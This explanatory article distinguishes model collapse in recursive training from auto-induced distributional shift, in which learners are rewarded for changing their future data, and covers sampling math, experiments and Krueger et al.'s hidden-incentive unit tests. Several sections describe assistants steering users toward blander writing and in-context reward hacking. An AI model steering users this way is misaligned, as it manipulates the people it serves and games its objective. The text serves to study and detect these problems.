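# Model collapse and the incentive to shape one's own training data: telling two feedback problems apart

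## Two problems that arise when a model's outputs become its data

A generative model learns patterns from a large collection of examples and then produces new examples of the same kind, such as text or images. When developers later collect examples to train its successor, these may include the released model's outputs or things people wrote under its influence. Researchers have described two problems that can result. In model collapse, small sampling and fitting errors compound from one round of training to the next, so rare cases disappear and variety shrinks. In incentive-driven shift, the learning process favours models that change their future data in ways that make their own task easier. The two problems have overlapping symptoms, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

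A *round* is one cycle of training a model, letting it produce outputs, and collecting data for the next training. *Synthetic data* are data produced by a model rather than drawn from people or the world. A *data distribution* gives the probability of each possible example, which for text means how often each phrasing appears. Stock phrases account for much of the probability. The *tail* of the distribution is the huge set of phrasings that each appear rarely, such as regional idioms or the working vocabulary of a small trade. *Variance* strictly measures how far numbers, such as sentence lengths, spread around their average, but people also use the word loosely for variety in general.

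*Training* adjusts a model's internal numbers to lower its *loss*, a score for how badly it predicts. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. If it assigned probability $p$ to the word that actually comes next, the loss on that word is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three. A model's average loss on a body of text therefore depends on both how well the model fits the text and how predictable the text is. Textbook machine learning treats the data as independent draws from one fixed distribution, so only a better fit can lower the loss. Once a model's outputs influence its later data, making that data easier to predict can also lower the loss. This is called *steering* for short.

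### How outputs come back

Model outputs become training data most directly when developers have a strong model write questions, explanations or worked reasoning and add the results to another model's training set. Many frontier laboratories now do this for the early, general stage of training, according to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs and several European universities. The paper's team trained small language models on an entirely synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens (word fragments), grounded in about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The models were competitive with open models of similar size. But the team ran into narrowing even before any second round. When they prompted one large model with rotating instructions, its questions fell into a small range of phrasings and formats. They then trained a separate model to write the questions and made it vary them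 along six dimensions, including the type of question and the kind of user asking.

A model's outputs can enter training data through the web without anyone planning it, because people publish what a model wrote and the next scrape picks it up. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from web crawls between 2019 and August 2026, correcting for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. This is a share of pages, so it doesn't translate directly into a share of anyone's training set. The figure was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, so a developer who favours well-linked sites will collect less of this text.

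The remaining route is through people, whose own writing and speech shift after they use a model. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched unscripted podcast conversations, where speakers can't paste in model text, for words that ChatGPT overuses. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" ran about 44% above its expected frequency between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell below its expected level, while "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. The same team had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms. When the participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

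This route is the hardest to police because the data really do come from people. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) describe model collapse as a loop in the data, whereas their own concern is with the people who produce the data. They argue that keeping old archives or filtering out synthetic text can keep a corpus clean, but that neither can make people's behaviour independent of the models again. They concede that the evidence that people are handing their decisions over to AI remains uneven.

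Knowing the route doesn't tell anyone which problem a system has. Either problem can travel by any of the three.

### One writing assistant, two versions of the story

Suppose a company's writing assistant suggests sentences for emails, articles and product descriptions. People accept many of the suggestions and publish the results. A year later, the company scrapes the web to train the assistant's successor.

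In the simpler version of the story, the successor only loses rare phrasings. Some idioms turn up about once in ten million sentences. The assistant saw such an idiom only a handful of times in training and rarely suggests it, so the text that people publish with the assistant's help contains it less often than their unaided writing would have. The next scrape is finite and may not contain the idiom at all. The successor then cannot learn it, and the successor's output makes the idiom even rarer in the following round's data. This is *tail loss*. If it continues for long enough, the spread of outputs can shrink towards a single point, which is *variance collapse*. Nothing rewards the successor for any of this, and its loss goes up on sentences where people still use the idiom, because it predicts the idiom worse than its predecessor did.

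Suppose the company instead runs twenty versions of the assistant at once, each with its own group of users. At the end of every month, it measures how well each version predicts the text its own users wrote that month, then replaces the four worst versions with copies of the four best. Two of the versions are equally good at predicting text from before the assistant existed, with a loss of 4 bits per word (the numbers in this example are invented). One completes single words. The other finishes whole sentences with stock phrases, which its users accept. By the end of the month, those users are writing blander text, on which the second version's loss is only 3.6 bits. The company keeps and copies that version, along with its stock phrases. Rare phrasings become scarcer in this case too, but here their scarcity lowers the second version's loss, which is why the company keeps it.

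The separate user groups matter because if the company scored every version on one shared pool of later text, a version that made the pool more predictable would largely improve the other versions' scores too, and so would gain little advantage over them.

The first half of this mechanism, that an assistant can make later text easier to predict, has some experimental support. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people caption photographs on a touchscreen keyboard that showed three suggested words always, never, or only when its confidence in them was high. They counted a word as predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the suggestions were visible, so that they could compare the texts regardless of how people had entered them. With suggestions, captions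 were shorter and contained fewer unpredictable words. For example, people would write "man" where they might otherwise have written "hitter" or "baseball player". The study did not select keyboards for this effect, which was a by-product of offering likely words. It would give a keyboard an advantage only under a selection process like the company's monthly cull.

### Where the two names come from

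*Auto-induced distributional shift* is the older of the two terms. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced it for a change in an algorithm's input distribution that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. A 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, had already described the hidden incentive, but without using that term. Their running example is a system that recommends news articles and is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing who uses the site or what they like until clicks are easier to predict.

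They stress that this kind of shift is not bad in itself. A collision alarm that works as intended changes its own data by helping drivers avoid crashes.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *model collapse* in *The Curse of Recursion*, which examined what would happen to language models once earlier models had written much of the text online. They adapted the name from "mode collapse", a known failure in which an image generator produces only a limited set of outputs. Their first draft called the effect "model dementia", but they dropped that name after readers objected that it trivialised the illness. The *Nature* version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes an early stage, in which models lose information about the tail of the data distribution, from a late stage, in which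 they converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. It attributes both stages to errors that compound over rounds of training, chiefly the error of learning from a finite sample, and reward plays no part in this explanation.

Later authors have used the term more broadly. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including vanishing tails, shrinking variance and any increase in loss on real data. They think that the catastrophic versions are mostly avoidable but that the threat to tails is real. Readers need to know what was measured to interpret a claim that a system "has model collapse".

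### Why people mix them up

The two problems are hard to tell apart partly because both are described as feedback. Schaeffer and colleagues call the setting of model collapse a "model-data feedback loop", and Krueger and colleagues write of "feedback effects" when a recommender drives some of its users away. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of how chatbots and their users may reinforce each other's beliefs, mentions model collapse in the same paragraph as in-context reward hacking, where a model over-optimises an objective while in use and causes harmful side effects. Both are feedback loops, but only in-context reward hacking involves an objective that the behaviour serves.

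A more careful classification doesn't necessarily separate the two problems, because people classify by other criteria. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) review research on predictions that alter what they predict, and list six kinds of feedback loop. In one of them, a group's share of the data falls with each retraining until the group is gone, which closely resembles tail loss. They also distinguish shifts that a deployed model causes from shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate model collapse from incentive-driven shift, because a deployed model causes both. In both stories about the writing assistant, if we treat the successive assistants as a single learner, the learner's outputs changed its later inputs, so both are auto-induced shift in the broad sense.

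The two problems can also be confused because both can reduce the variety of the data, so a fall in variety alone doesn't show which one has occurred. In the simplest mathematical models of collapse, the distribution ends at a single point. In the news site that Krueger and colleagues simulated, the audience typically ended up consisting of a single type of user.

### Asking where the credit goes

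In any system, the two problems can be told apart by asking whether the learning process credits the learner for its outputs' effect on later data. A behaviour is credited if that effect makes it more common in the learner or in the population of learners. This happens in the story with the monthly cull but not in the simple story about the writing assistant. There, the scrape is a fixed file by the time the successor's training begins, so nothing the successor writes can change its loss on that file.

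Krueger and colleagues supply a vocabulary for the cases in between. They describe an incentive in three steps:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. If blander text is easier to predict, the incentive to make people write blandly is present for any assistant whose score depends on later text.
- It is *revealed* if the learner would come to do it, more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience.
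- It is *pursued* if the learner actually does it.

A *hidden incentive* is an incentive that is present but not revealed. The usual way to hide one is to use a *myopic learner*, which trains only on the immediate result of each output. An assistant that learns only from its error on the next word is myopic, because its training signal never includes the effect of its suggestions on next month's text.

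However, a myopic learner may be part of a larger process that isn't myopic. An *outer loop* selects or adjusts learners by their results. The monthly cull is an outer loop modelled on population-based training, a technique that trains many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the weakest with copies of the strongest. Each assistant in the story still learns only from its next-word error, and the company never changed the loss. But the cull compares the assistants after their suggestions have had a month to affect their users, so the incentive that training had hidden can return at the level of the population. In toy tests, Krueger and colleagues found that adding this kind of outer loop could be enough to produce steering in learners that had shown almost none.

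An outer loop can be a human process. For example, a product team might try two versions of the assistant on separate groups of users for a quarter, then ship whichever version better predicts what its own group wrote. The team is then running an outer loop, probably without thinking of it as part of training. The strength of the resulting pressure depends on how often the team chooses, how many versions it chooses between and how much the versions differ in their effect on users. With two versions and four decisions a year, the pressure may be too weak to matter.

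A model may not pursue a revealed incentive, either because steering is too hard to learn or because it gains more from fitting the data better. Hiding an incentive does not rule out the behaviour either, as Krueger and colleagues point out, since it can still occur by accident. For example, the captioning keyboard made people's writing more predictable, although it was not selected for that effect.

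## Estimating what a model loses by training on its own output

Someone who finds that a system's outputs have narrowed needs to know how much narrowing to expect when nothing rewards it. This can be calculated with arithmetic in simple cases, but for language models it has to be measured in experiments. Their results range from almost no damage to near-total failure within ten rounds of training, and much of that range comes from differences in how the teams drew samples and what they measured.

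### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is the finite-sample error behind the writing assistant's lost idiom. The second is limited expressiveness, where the model cannot represent the data exactly. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps puts probability in the gap between them, where there are no data. The third is imperfect fitting, where a model that could represent the data exactly may still fail to do so because of its training procedure or objective, however much data it has.

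If the other errors are absent, limited expressiveness adds error only in the first round, because after that the single bell curve can copy itself perfectly. Finite sampling adds new error every round, so it is the natural one to calculate first. A more flexible model isn't automatically safer, because although it may fit the true distribution better, it may also learn the chance quirks of one sample and pass them on to the next.

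### A rare phrase in a finite sample

If an event has probability $q$, the chance that it is missing from a training set of $M$ independent samples is $(1-q)^M$. For $q = 1/1000$ and $M = 1000$, this is about 37%.

If the next model gives every event a probability equal to its frequency in the sample, the event's probability becomes zero in 37% of cases. No later sample from that model can contain the event, so only data from outside the loop can bring it back.

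In the other 63% of cases the event survives, with an average probability of about 1.6 in a thousand. The average over all cases is therefore still one in a thousand, so a team that averaged over many runs would see no change. But each run keeps drifting until one event has all the probability. Shumailov and colleagues show that an event that starts with probability $q$ has probability $q$ of being the last one left.

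How quickly this happens depends on how often the event occurs in the original data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that a word that occurs $c$ times in that data survives $k$ rounds with probability at least $1 - e^{-c/k}$. A word that occurs ten times therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting ten rounds and at least about a 10% chance of lasting a hundred. A word that occurs a thousand times is nearly certain to last a hundred rounds. They tested the theory on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using simple models that predict words from counts of short word sequences. They generated a million tokens in each round, and the share of distinct tokens that survived stayed close to the predicted bounds.

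The writing assistant's idiom turns up once in ten million sentences, so a scrape of 100 million sentences would contain about ten copies. A learner that only matched frequencies would probably still have the idiom after ten rounds. A scrape of ten million sentences would contain about one copy, and the lower bound on the idiom's chance of surviving ten rounds would drop to roughly 10%.

Real language models don't work by counting, so they may lose rare phrases more slowly or more quickly than the formula predicts. A model that starts each round from pretrained weights may still produce a phrase that is missing from the latest data, because those weights reflect older human text. But a model may also underestimate how often rare phrases occur in its data, which makes them disappear faster.

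### A spread that shrinks while its average stays put

For a quantity that varies continuously, such as sentence length, the usual example is the Gaussian, or bell curve, which its mean and variance describe completely. In each round, draw $n = 100$ numbers from the current curve, estimate their mean and variance, and use the estimates as the next curve. The standard variance estimate divides by $n-1$ rather than $n$, which makes it unbiased, meaning correct on average. Each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor:

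$$\sigma_{k+1}^2 = \sigma_k^2 \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

Here $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is the sum of $n-1$ squared draws from a standard normal distribution. The factor has a variance of $2/(n-1)$ and an average of 1, so the model's variance, averaged over many runs, stays constant.

A typical run nevertheless loses variance, because the factors multiply. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original amount. We can estimate the loss using logarithms and the approximation $\log x \approx (x-1) - (x-1)^2/2$ for a factor $x$ near 1. The first term averages zero, and the second averages minus half the factor's variance, which is $-1/(n-1)$. With $n = 100$, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/99 per round, or about 1.01 over a hundred rounds. Since $e^{-1.01} \approx 0.36$, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance, or 60% of its standard deviation (the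 square root of the variance).

A minority of runs with large variances keep the average high. By the same calculation, about a quarter of runs have more variance after a hundred rounds than they started with. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows how misleading averages can become in a version where the mean is known. With $n$ samples per round, the average squared error of the variance after $T$ rounds is $((1+2/n)^T - 1)\sigma^4$, which is about $6.2\sigma^4$ for 100 samples and 100 rounds. This error grows without limit as the rounds continue, even though the variance of almost every run goes to zero. A company has one line of successive models, so the typical run is a better guide for it than the average.

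The mean also drifts, taking a random step each round with standard deviation $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$, which for $n = 100$ is a tenth of the current spread. After a hundred rounds, its root-mean-square distance from the true mean across many runs is one original standard deviation. Within a single run, the steps get smaller as the spread shrinks, so the mean eventually settles at a value other than the true mean.

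These two effects are easy to confuse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian case, the variance goes to zero and the expected distance between the original curve and the latest one grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows without limit because the mean wanders. The loss of variance can add only a bounded amount to the distance.

Suresh and colleagues prove that the probability of the standard deviation still exceeding $\epsilon$ after $k$ rounds is at most $(\sigma_0/\epsilon)\,e^{-k/(4n-1)}$. With $n = 100$, this guarantees with 95% probability that the standard deviation is below a tenth of its original value after about 2,100 rounds. By the logarithm calculation, a typical run gets there after about 450 rounds, which is compatible with the bound because the bound has to cover nearly every run. At a hundred rounds, the bound is too loose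 to confirm or contradict the 36% figure.

In both calculations, the time to collapse is proportional to $n$. With a million samples per round, a typical run would lose about 0.01% of its variance in a hundred rounds. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow when datasets are large and the fitting is close to optimal. At that scale, finite sampling alone can remove rare phrases, but it can't explain why language models in experiments have lost most of their variety in under ten rounds.

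### What biased sampling does without any sampling error

With unlimited samples, exact fitting and unbiased sampling, a model can be retrained on its own output indefinitely without loss, because the sample has the model's distribution and the next model has the sample's distribution. If the sampling is biased, the outputs narrow, even with unlimited data and exact fitting.

Developers often deliberately bias sampling toward more likely outputs, because these tend to read better. One common control is the *temperature*, $T$. The sampler raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and a temperature near 0 puts almost all the probability on the most likely word (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026).

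Suppose a model uses two phrasings 60% and 40% of the time, and each round trains it on its own output sampled at a temperature of 0.9, with unlimited data and exact fitting. Each round raises the ratio between the two phrasings to the power 1/0.9, and these exponents multiply over successive rounds. The split is 76 to 24 after ten rounds and 97 to 3 after twenty. A phrasing that starts at one in a thousand, with a single alternative, falls to about one in 400 million after ten rounds. This is far faster than the loss from finite sampling, and a larger dataset doesn't slow it.

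Other methods cut off the tail directly. *Top-k sampling* chooses only among the $k$ most likely tokens. *Nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95, so all other tokens have zero probability after a single round. *Beam search*, which is more drastic, tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one it finds. A prompt therefore always gets the same continuation, even if the model assigns nearly the same probability to many others.

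Image generators have similar controls. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes them all with one number, $\lambda$. In the Gaussian case, $\lambda$ multiplies the variance before sampling. With unlimited data and $\lambda = 0.9$, ten rounds of training leave $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the original variance.

Their team also trained a series of StyleGAN2 models to generate faces, each using only images from the previous model. They measured precision (how realistic the images are) and recall (how much of the real variety they cover). With unbiased sampling, both fell. With biased sampling ($\lambda = 0.7$), recall fell faster, but precision was higher than in the unbiased runs, so someone who inspected the images one at a time could easily have preferred the biased series.

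### The experiment that made the term famous

In the best-known language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, by continuing its training on a smaller dataset, WikiText-2. They then cut WikiText-2 into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, using a five-way beam search. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. They ran the whole series five times.

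The researchers scored every model by its *perplexity* on real test text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, so a perplexity of 34 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real text. When later rounds included no original data, the models' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each round included a random 10% of the original data and training ran for ten passes instead of five, the degradation was minor.

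The generated text narrowed, with more of it being text to which the original model assigned a high probability. It also contained more errors, meaning text that the original model would hardly ever produce. In one example, after nine rounds, a prompt about church towers led the model to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition did not fully explain the change, because perplexity doubled compared with the original when the team penalised repeated phrases.

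This result is mainly of historical interest. The model was tiny by current standards, each round discarded most or all of the real data, and the text was generated with beam search, which reduces variety even without sampling error. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, developers had largely abandoned beam search for conversational and creative text by 2026.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested how much the method of sampling tokens matters. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on WikiText-2, then ran nine rounds of training on purely synthetic continuations, comparing six sampling methods. Perplexity is again measured on real test text. The diversity score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a text repeats word sequences. Human text scored 88.8.

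| Sampling method | SmolLM2 perplexity, start to round 9 | SmolLM2 diversity | GPT-2 perplexity, start to round 9 | GPT-2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 13.4 to 90.2 | 7.0 to 3.0 | 29.3 to 82.7 | 1.0 to 0.7 |
| Beam search | 13.4 to 88.9 | 6.8 to 2.9 | 29.3 to 78.1 | 16.8 to 10.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 13.4 to 23.7 | 83.0 to 24.4 | 29.2 to 44.6 | 87.8 to 25.1 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 13.4 to 21.8 | 87.4 to 47.4 | 29.3 to 49.0 | 92.3 to 86.7 |
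| Top-k, 50 tokens | 13.4 to 19.0 | 82.6 to 57.4 | 29.3 to 48.4 | 84.6 to 70.2 |
| Unbiased sampling | 13.4 to 14.8 | 90.8 to 91.6 | 29.3 to 58.6 | 94.9 to 99.8 |

SmolLM2 behaved much as the calculations suggest. Training on its own beam search output ruined it, while training on unbiased samples barely changed it. Even sampling at a temperature of 0.9 cut its diversity score by about 70%.

GPT-2 doesn't fit the pattern, because unbiased sampling gave it the worst perplexity of the four random methods. Its diversity started above the human level and rose further, while MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text that also runs to 100, fell from 90 to 7. This is probably because GPT-2 is the weaker model and assigns a little probability to many nonsensical continuations, which unbiased sampling includes in the next round's data and truncation leaves out. If so, the damage came from the model's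 errors rather than from lost tails, and no single sampling method would be safe for every model.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeated the beam-search design for ten rounds with OPT-125m and a 350-million-parameter version. When a single model trained only on its own outputs, the larger one started out better but deteriorated more steeply in later rounds. Replacing 10% of the synthetic data with real data lowered perplexity here too.

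### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The share of synthetic data strongly affects how much a model loses, but the effect depends on the kind of text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters over 20 generations on tweets, Reddit posts or Wikipedia paragraphs. Each generation added a mix of synthetic and new human texts to a growing pool. On one collection of tweets, the models hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. Quality and diversity fell further at an eighth and at a quarter, and the losses levelled off at about a half. Some of the other datasets showed much smaller losses. On Wikipedia, the largest losses came at intermediate shares, which the researchers tentatively attribute to an interaction between the models' biases and the human text.

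A longer experiment, in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), retrained a language model 50 times. With no real data, the number of distinct short word sequences fell nearly to zero, and perplexity on unseen WikiText steadily worsened. A modest share of real data in each round prevented both.

For computer code, tests can show whether a model still does its job. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, put four code models through five rounds, fine-tuning each on 5,000 of its own programs per round. They used HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and recorded how often a single attempt passed. With no filtering of the programs:

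- Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B fell from 37.2% to 4.3%.
- StarCoder2-3B fell from 27.4% to 10.4%.
- SantaCoder fell from 17.1% to 7.3%.
- Code Llama-7B fell from 28.7% to 13.4%.

The starting scores are from the original models, before any fine-tuning, so some of the decline could come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of prompts rather than from errors that compound over rounds.

These totals don't show which features of the language disappear. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked 17 features over eleven generations in five models, using a temperature of 0.9 with top-k and nucleus sampling. In GPT-2, question marks fell by 92% and passive constructions by 56%, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. Several standard measures of complexity also rose, including average sentence-tree depth, which rose by 45%, so a developer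 who tracked only those measures would have concluded that the text was getting richer.

Liu argues that how fast a feature declines depends more on how many nested grammatical relations it needs than on how rare it is. Across the five models, this "structural depth" correlated with the rate of decline at 0.54, compared with 0.23 for frequency. This result challenges the simple account of tail loss, but it isn't decisive. In GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was not statistically significant, and exclamation marks, which Liu assigns the lowest depth, fell by 99%. Because the sampling was biased, these losses also don't show the effect of finite samples alone.

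Some rapid collapse has turned out to come from a faulty setting in the sampling software. Random number generators start from a number called a *seed*, and the same seed reproduces the same draws. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B for three rounds, each time on 2,100 of its own continuations. The share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when all requests in all rounds used the same seed. It ended at 0.95 when each round used a new seed for all its requests, and stayed near 0.999 when each request had its own seed.

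In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a shared seed gives every request the same random draws at each step, which favours the same tokens in otherwise unrelated texts. Fine-tuning then makes those tokens more probable, and when the next round repeats the same draws, they appear in even more texts. This mechanism has nothing to do with rare events. Seven models from five families quickly lost variety with a shared seed, but all seven kept it when each request had its own. Liu and Han also found signs of the fault in the published data of a peer-reviewed collapse study that used Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model.

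With separate seeds, which removed the repeated draws, five of eight models drifted slowly, as the theory of accumulating error would suggest. The other three became incoherent within three rounds, although their share of unique sequences stayed high.

### One result under eight definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse, which concern the loss on real data, the shape of the distribution, and the benefit of adding more data. They use the OPT-125m experiment, as it appeared in the 2023 draft, to show that one result can meet some definitions and not others. By their reading, perplexity on real text rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

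| Definition | What counts as collapse | The OPT-125m result |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in loss | Loss on real data gets much worse, quickly | Depends on the threshold |
| Any rise in loss | Loss on real data is higher than after training on real data alone | Yes |
| Diverging loss | Loss on real data grows without limit | No |
| Collapsing variance | The spread of outputs shrinks towards zero | Unclear |
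| Changed scaling law | Adding data no longer improves the model at the usual rate | No test of this |
| Lost or merged modes | Whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together | No |
| Lost tail | Rare real examples vanish | No |
| Invented data | The model produces examples unlike any real data | Yes |

Schaeffer and colleagues reached the verdicts on diverging loss, modes, tails and invented data. The other verdicts follow from the experiment's design and the perplexity curve. Their "no" on tails is open to question, because perplexity averaged over a test set is a weak measure of how well a model handles rare examples, and the generated text did shift towards text to which the original model assigned high probability.

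Two teams also disagreed about whether a single graph showed collapse. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 models on a mixture of real and synthetic faces. A standard measure of distance from real images doubled by the fifth round, then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the models had become worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser's team counted the same curve as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the distance had stopped growing. Both descriptions of the curve are accurate, but a developer choosing a model would want to know that the distance had doubled, whether or not it is called collapse.

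### What to measure

The results above are a reason to measure tail coverage, diversity and loss on held-out real data separately, since each can look fine while another gets worse.

Measuring *tail coverage* requires a list of rare items, drawn up before the first round. To have a 95% chance of seeing an item of probability $q$ at least once in the model's outputs, a team needs about $3/q$ outputs, which is 3,000 for a one-in-a-thousand item and 30 million sentences for the writing assistant's idiom. A sample of 250 texts, the size that Kovač and colleagues used to score quality and diversity, would miss a one-in-a-thousand item 78% of the time. It usually takes less computation to give the model real sentences that contain the rare items and record its loss on them.

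Counting a rare category isn't enough, because its typical members can disappear while the count holds up. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on small pictures of clothing for six rounds, adding random distortions to some of the synthetic data. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share in the reference data. The distortions had caused the classifier to label other items as bags, and had made the real bags less typical.

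The target for *diversity* is the level in human text, so a higher score is not always better. GPT-2 got a near-perfect score with text that hardly resembled human writing. A team should also compare outputs with one another, because a measure of repetition within each text would give a high score to a model that answered every prompt with the same varied paragraph. Every request needs its own random seed, or the test may measure the software fault that Liu and Han found.

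*Loss on held-out real data* requires a fixed set of human text that never enters training, preferably from before the loop began. A model's loss on its own outputs can't replace this measure. In the GPT-2 series that Liu studied, perplexity on the model's own text fell from 41.2 to 13.1 as questions and passives disappeared. That drop could be mistaken for learning or for steering, although nothing in the set-up rewarded the model for making its data easier. Held-out text avoids this mistake, but its average loss still hides the tail. An idiom that appears once in ten million sentences can vanish from a model without changing the reported average, so loss on rare sentences needs to be measured separately.

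## Checking whether a learner is credited for changing its future data

A falling loss on a model's own text, as in Liu's GPT-2 series, doesn't show whether anything rewarded the model for making that text predictable. To learn that, one has to look at how the experiment trained the model, and the same goes for a deployed system. The check consists of three questions, in this order:

1. What can the learner's outputs change about the data it will meet later?
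2. Would such a change improve the learner's score? If so, the incentive is present.
3. Which part of the learning process would register the improvement and favour the learner for it? If some part would, the incentive is revealed. If no part would, it is hidden.

A description of the system is often enough to answer all three questions. An experiment is needed to find out whether the learner pursues any incentive the description reveals.

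### What can change, and whether the change pays

A learner's outputs can change who supplies the data (*covariate shift*) or what the same people do (*concept shift*). A news site that runs inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away. It may also change the readers who stay, since people who have seen a false story once are more likely to believe it later. Users who dislike the writing assistant's stock phrases may cancel their subscriptions, and those who remain may start to write more blandly.

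People also change for other reasons, so the first question needs a baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) measures a system's influence against how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. The company could approximate this baseline with a group of users who see no suggestions.

Some of the changes a learner causes in its future data make its score worse. Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthma patients, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors trusted the prediction and gave them less care, more of them would die and the prediction would become wrong. The model would have caused a harmful shift in its own data, but it has no incentive to do so because the shift would raise its loss.

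The answer to the second question also depends on which data the score uses. If the company scored its assistant only on text from before the assistant's release, nothing users wrote afterwards could affect the result. The monthly cull scores each version on the past month's text, so the incentive is present there.

### Where the credit could come in

Memorising a test set is a familiar example of a hidden incentive in machine learning. A model would do better on the test if it had memorised the answers, but developers keep the test set out of training, so no update moves the model towards memorising the answers. The incentive remains, and it takes effect if the test questions leak into the training data.

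For incentives to change data, the third question means going through every process that alters a learner or chooses between learners. These include weight updates, running averages of how much each action earns, searches over training settings, culls, and the meetings at which people decide what to ship. A process can credit a learner for changing its data if it meets two conditions:

- It scores the learner on data that came after the learner's outputs.
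- The learner influenced those data more than its rivals did.

When the company trains a successor on a completed scrape, the weight updates don't meet the first condition. If the company decides which versions to discard by scoring them all on the same pool of later text, that selection largely fails the second condition.

A language model can also react to feedback without a weight update. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) traces in-context reward hacking to feedback loops of this kind, in which a model's outputs affect the world and the world affects its later outputs. So a model that can read the results of its earlier outputs in its prompt needs a separate check, even if training gives it no credit for influence.

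The third question is hard to settle by watching a real product. If a recommender doesn't drive its hard-to-predict users away, the incentive may be hidden, or the recommender may have failed to learn which articles would do so. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tasks so simple that a learner should almost certainly act on the incentive if it is revealed. They call these *unit tests*, a programmer's term for small checks on one piece of a program.

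### A prediction task with a lever in it

In the supervised test, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers at every step. Both are drawn at random from bell curves centred on zero. One, which we call the lever, always has variance 1. The other number normally has variance 1 too, but if the learner's prediction for the lever is above 0.5, the other number is exactly zero on the next step.

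The loss is the squared error. If a target has mean 0 and variance $v$, a prediction of $p$ has an expected squared error of $v + p^2$. Adding up the two targets gives the following costs per step:

$$\text{honest, predicting 0 and 0:}\quad 1 + 1 = 2$$

$$\text{steering, predicting just over 0.5 and 0:}\quad (1 + 0.5^2) + 0 = 1.25$$

On the first step, the loss from steering is 2.25, because the other target still has its full variance. On the second step, the loss drops to 1.25. The total over two steps is 3.5, compared with 4 for honest prediction, so there is clearly an incentive to steer.

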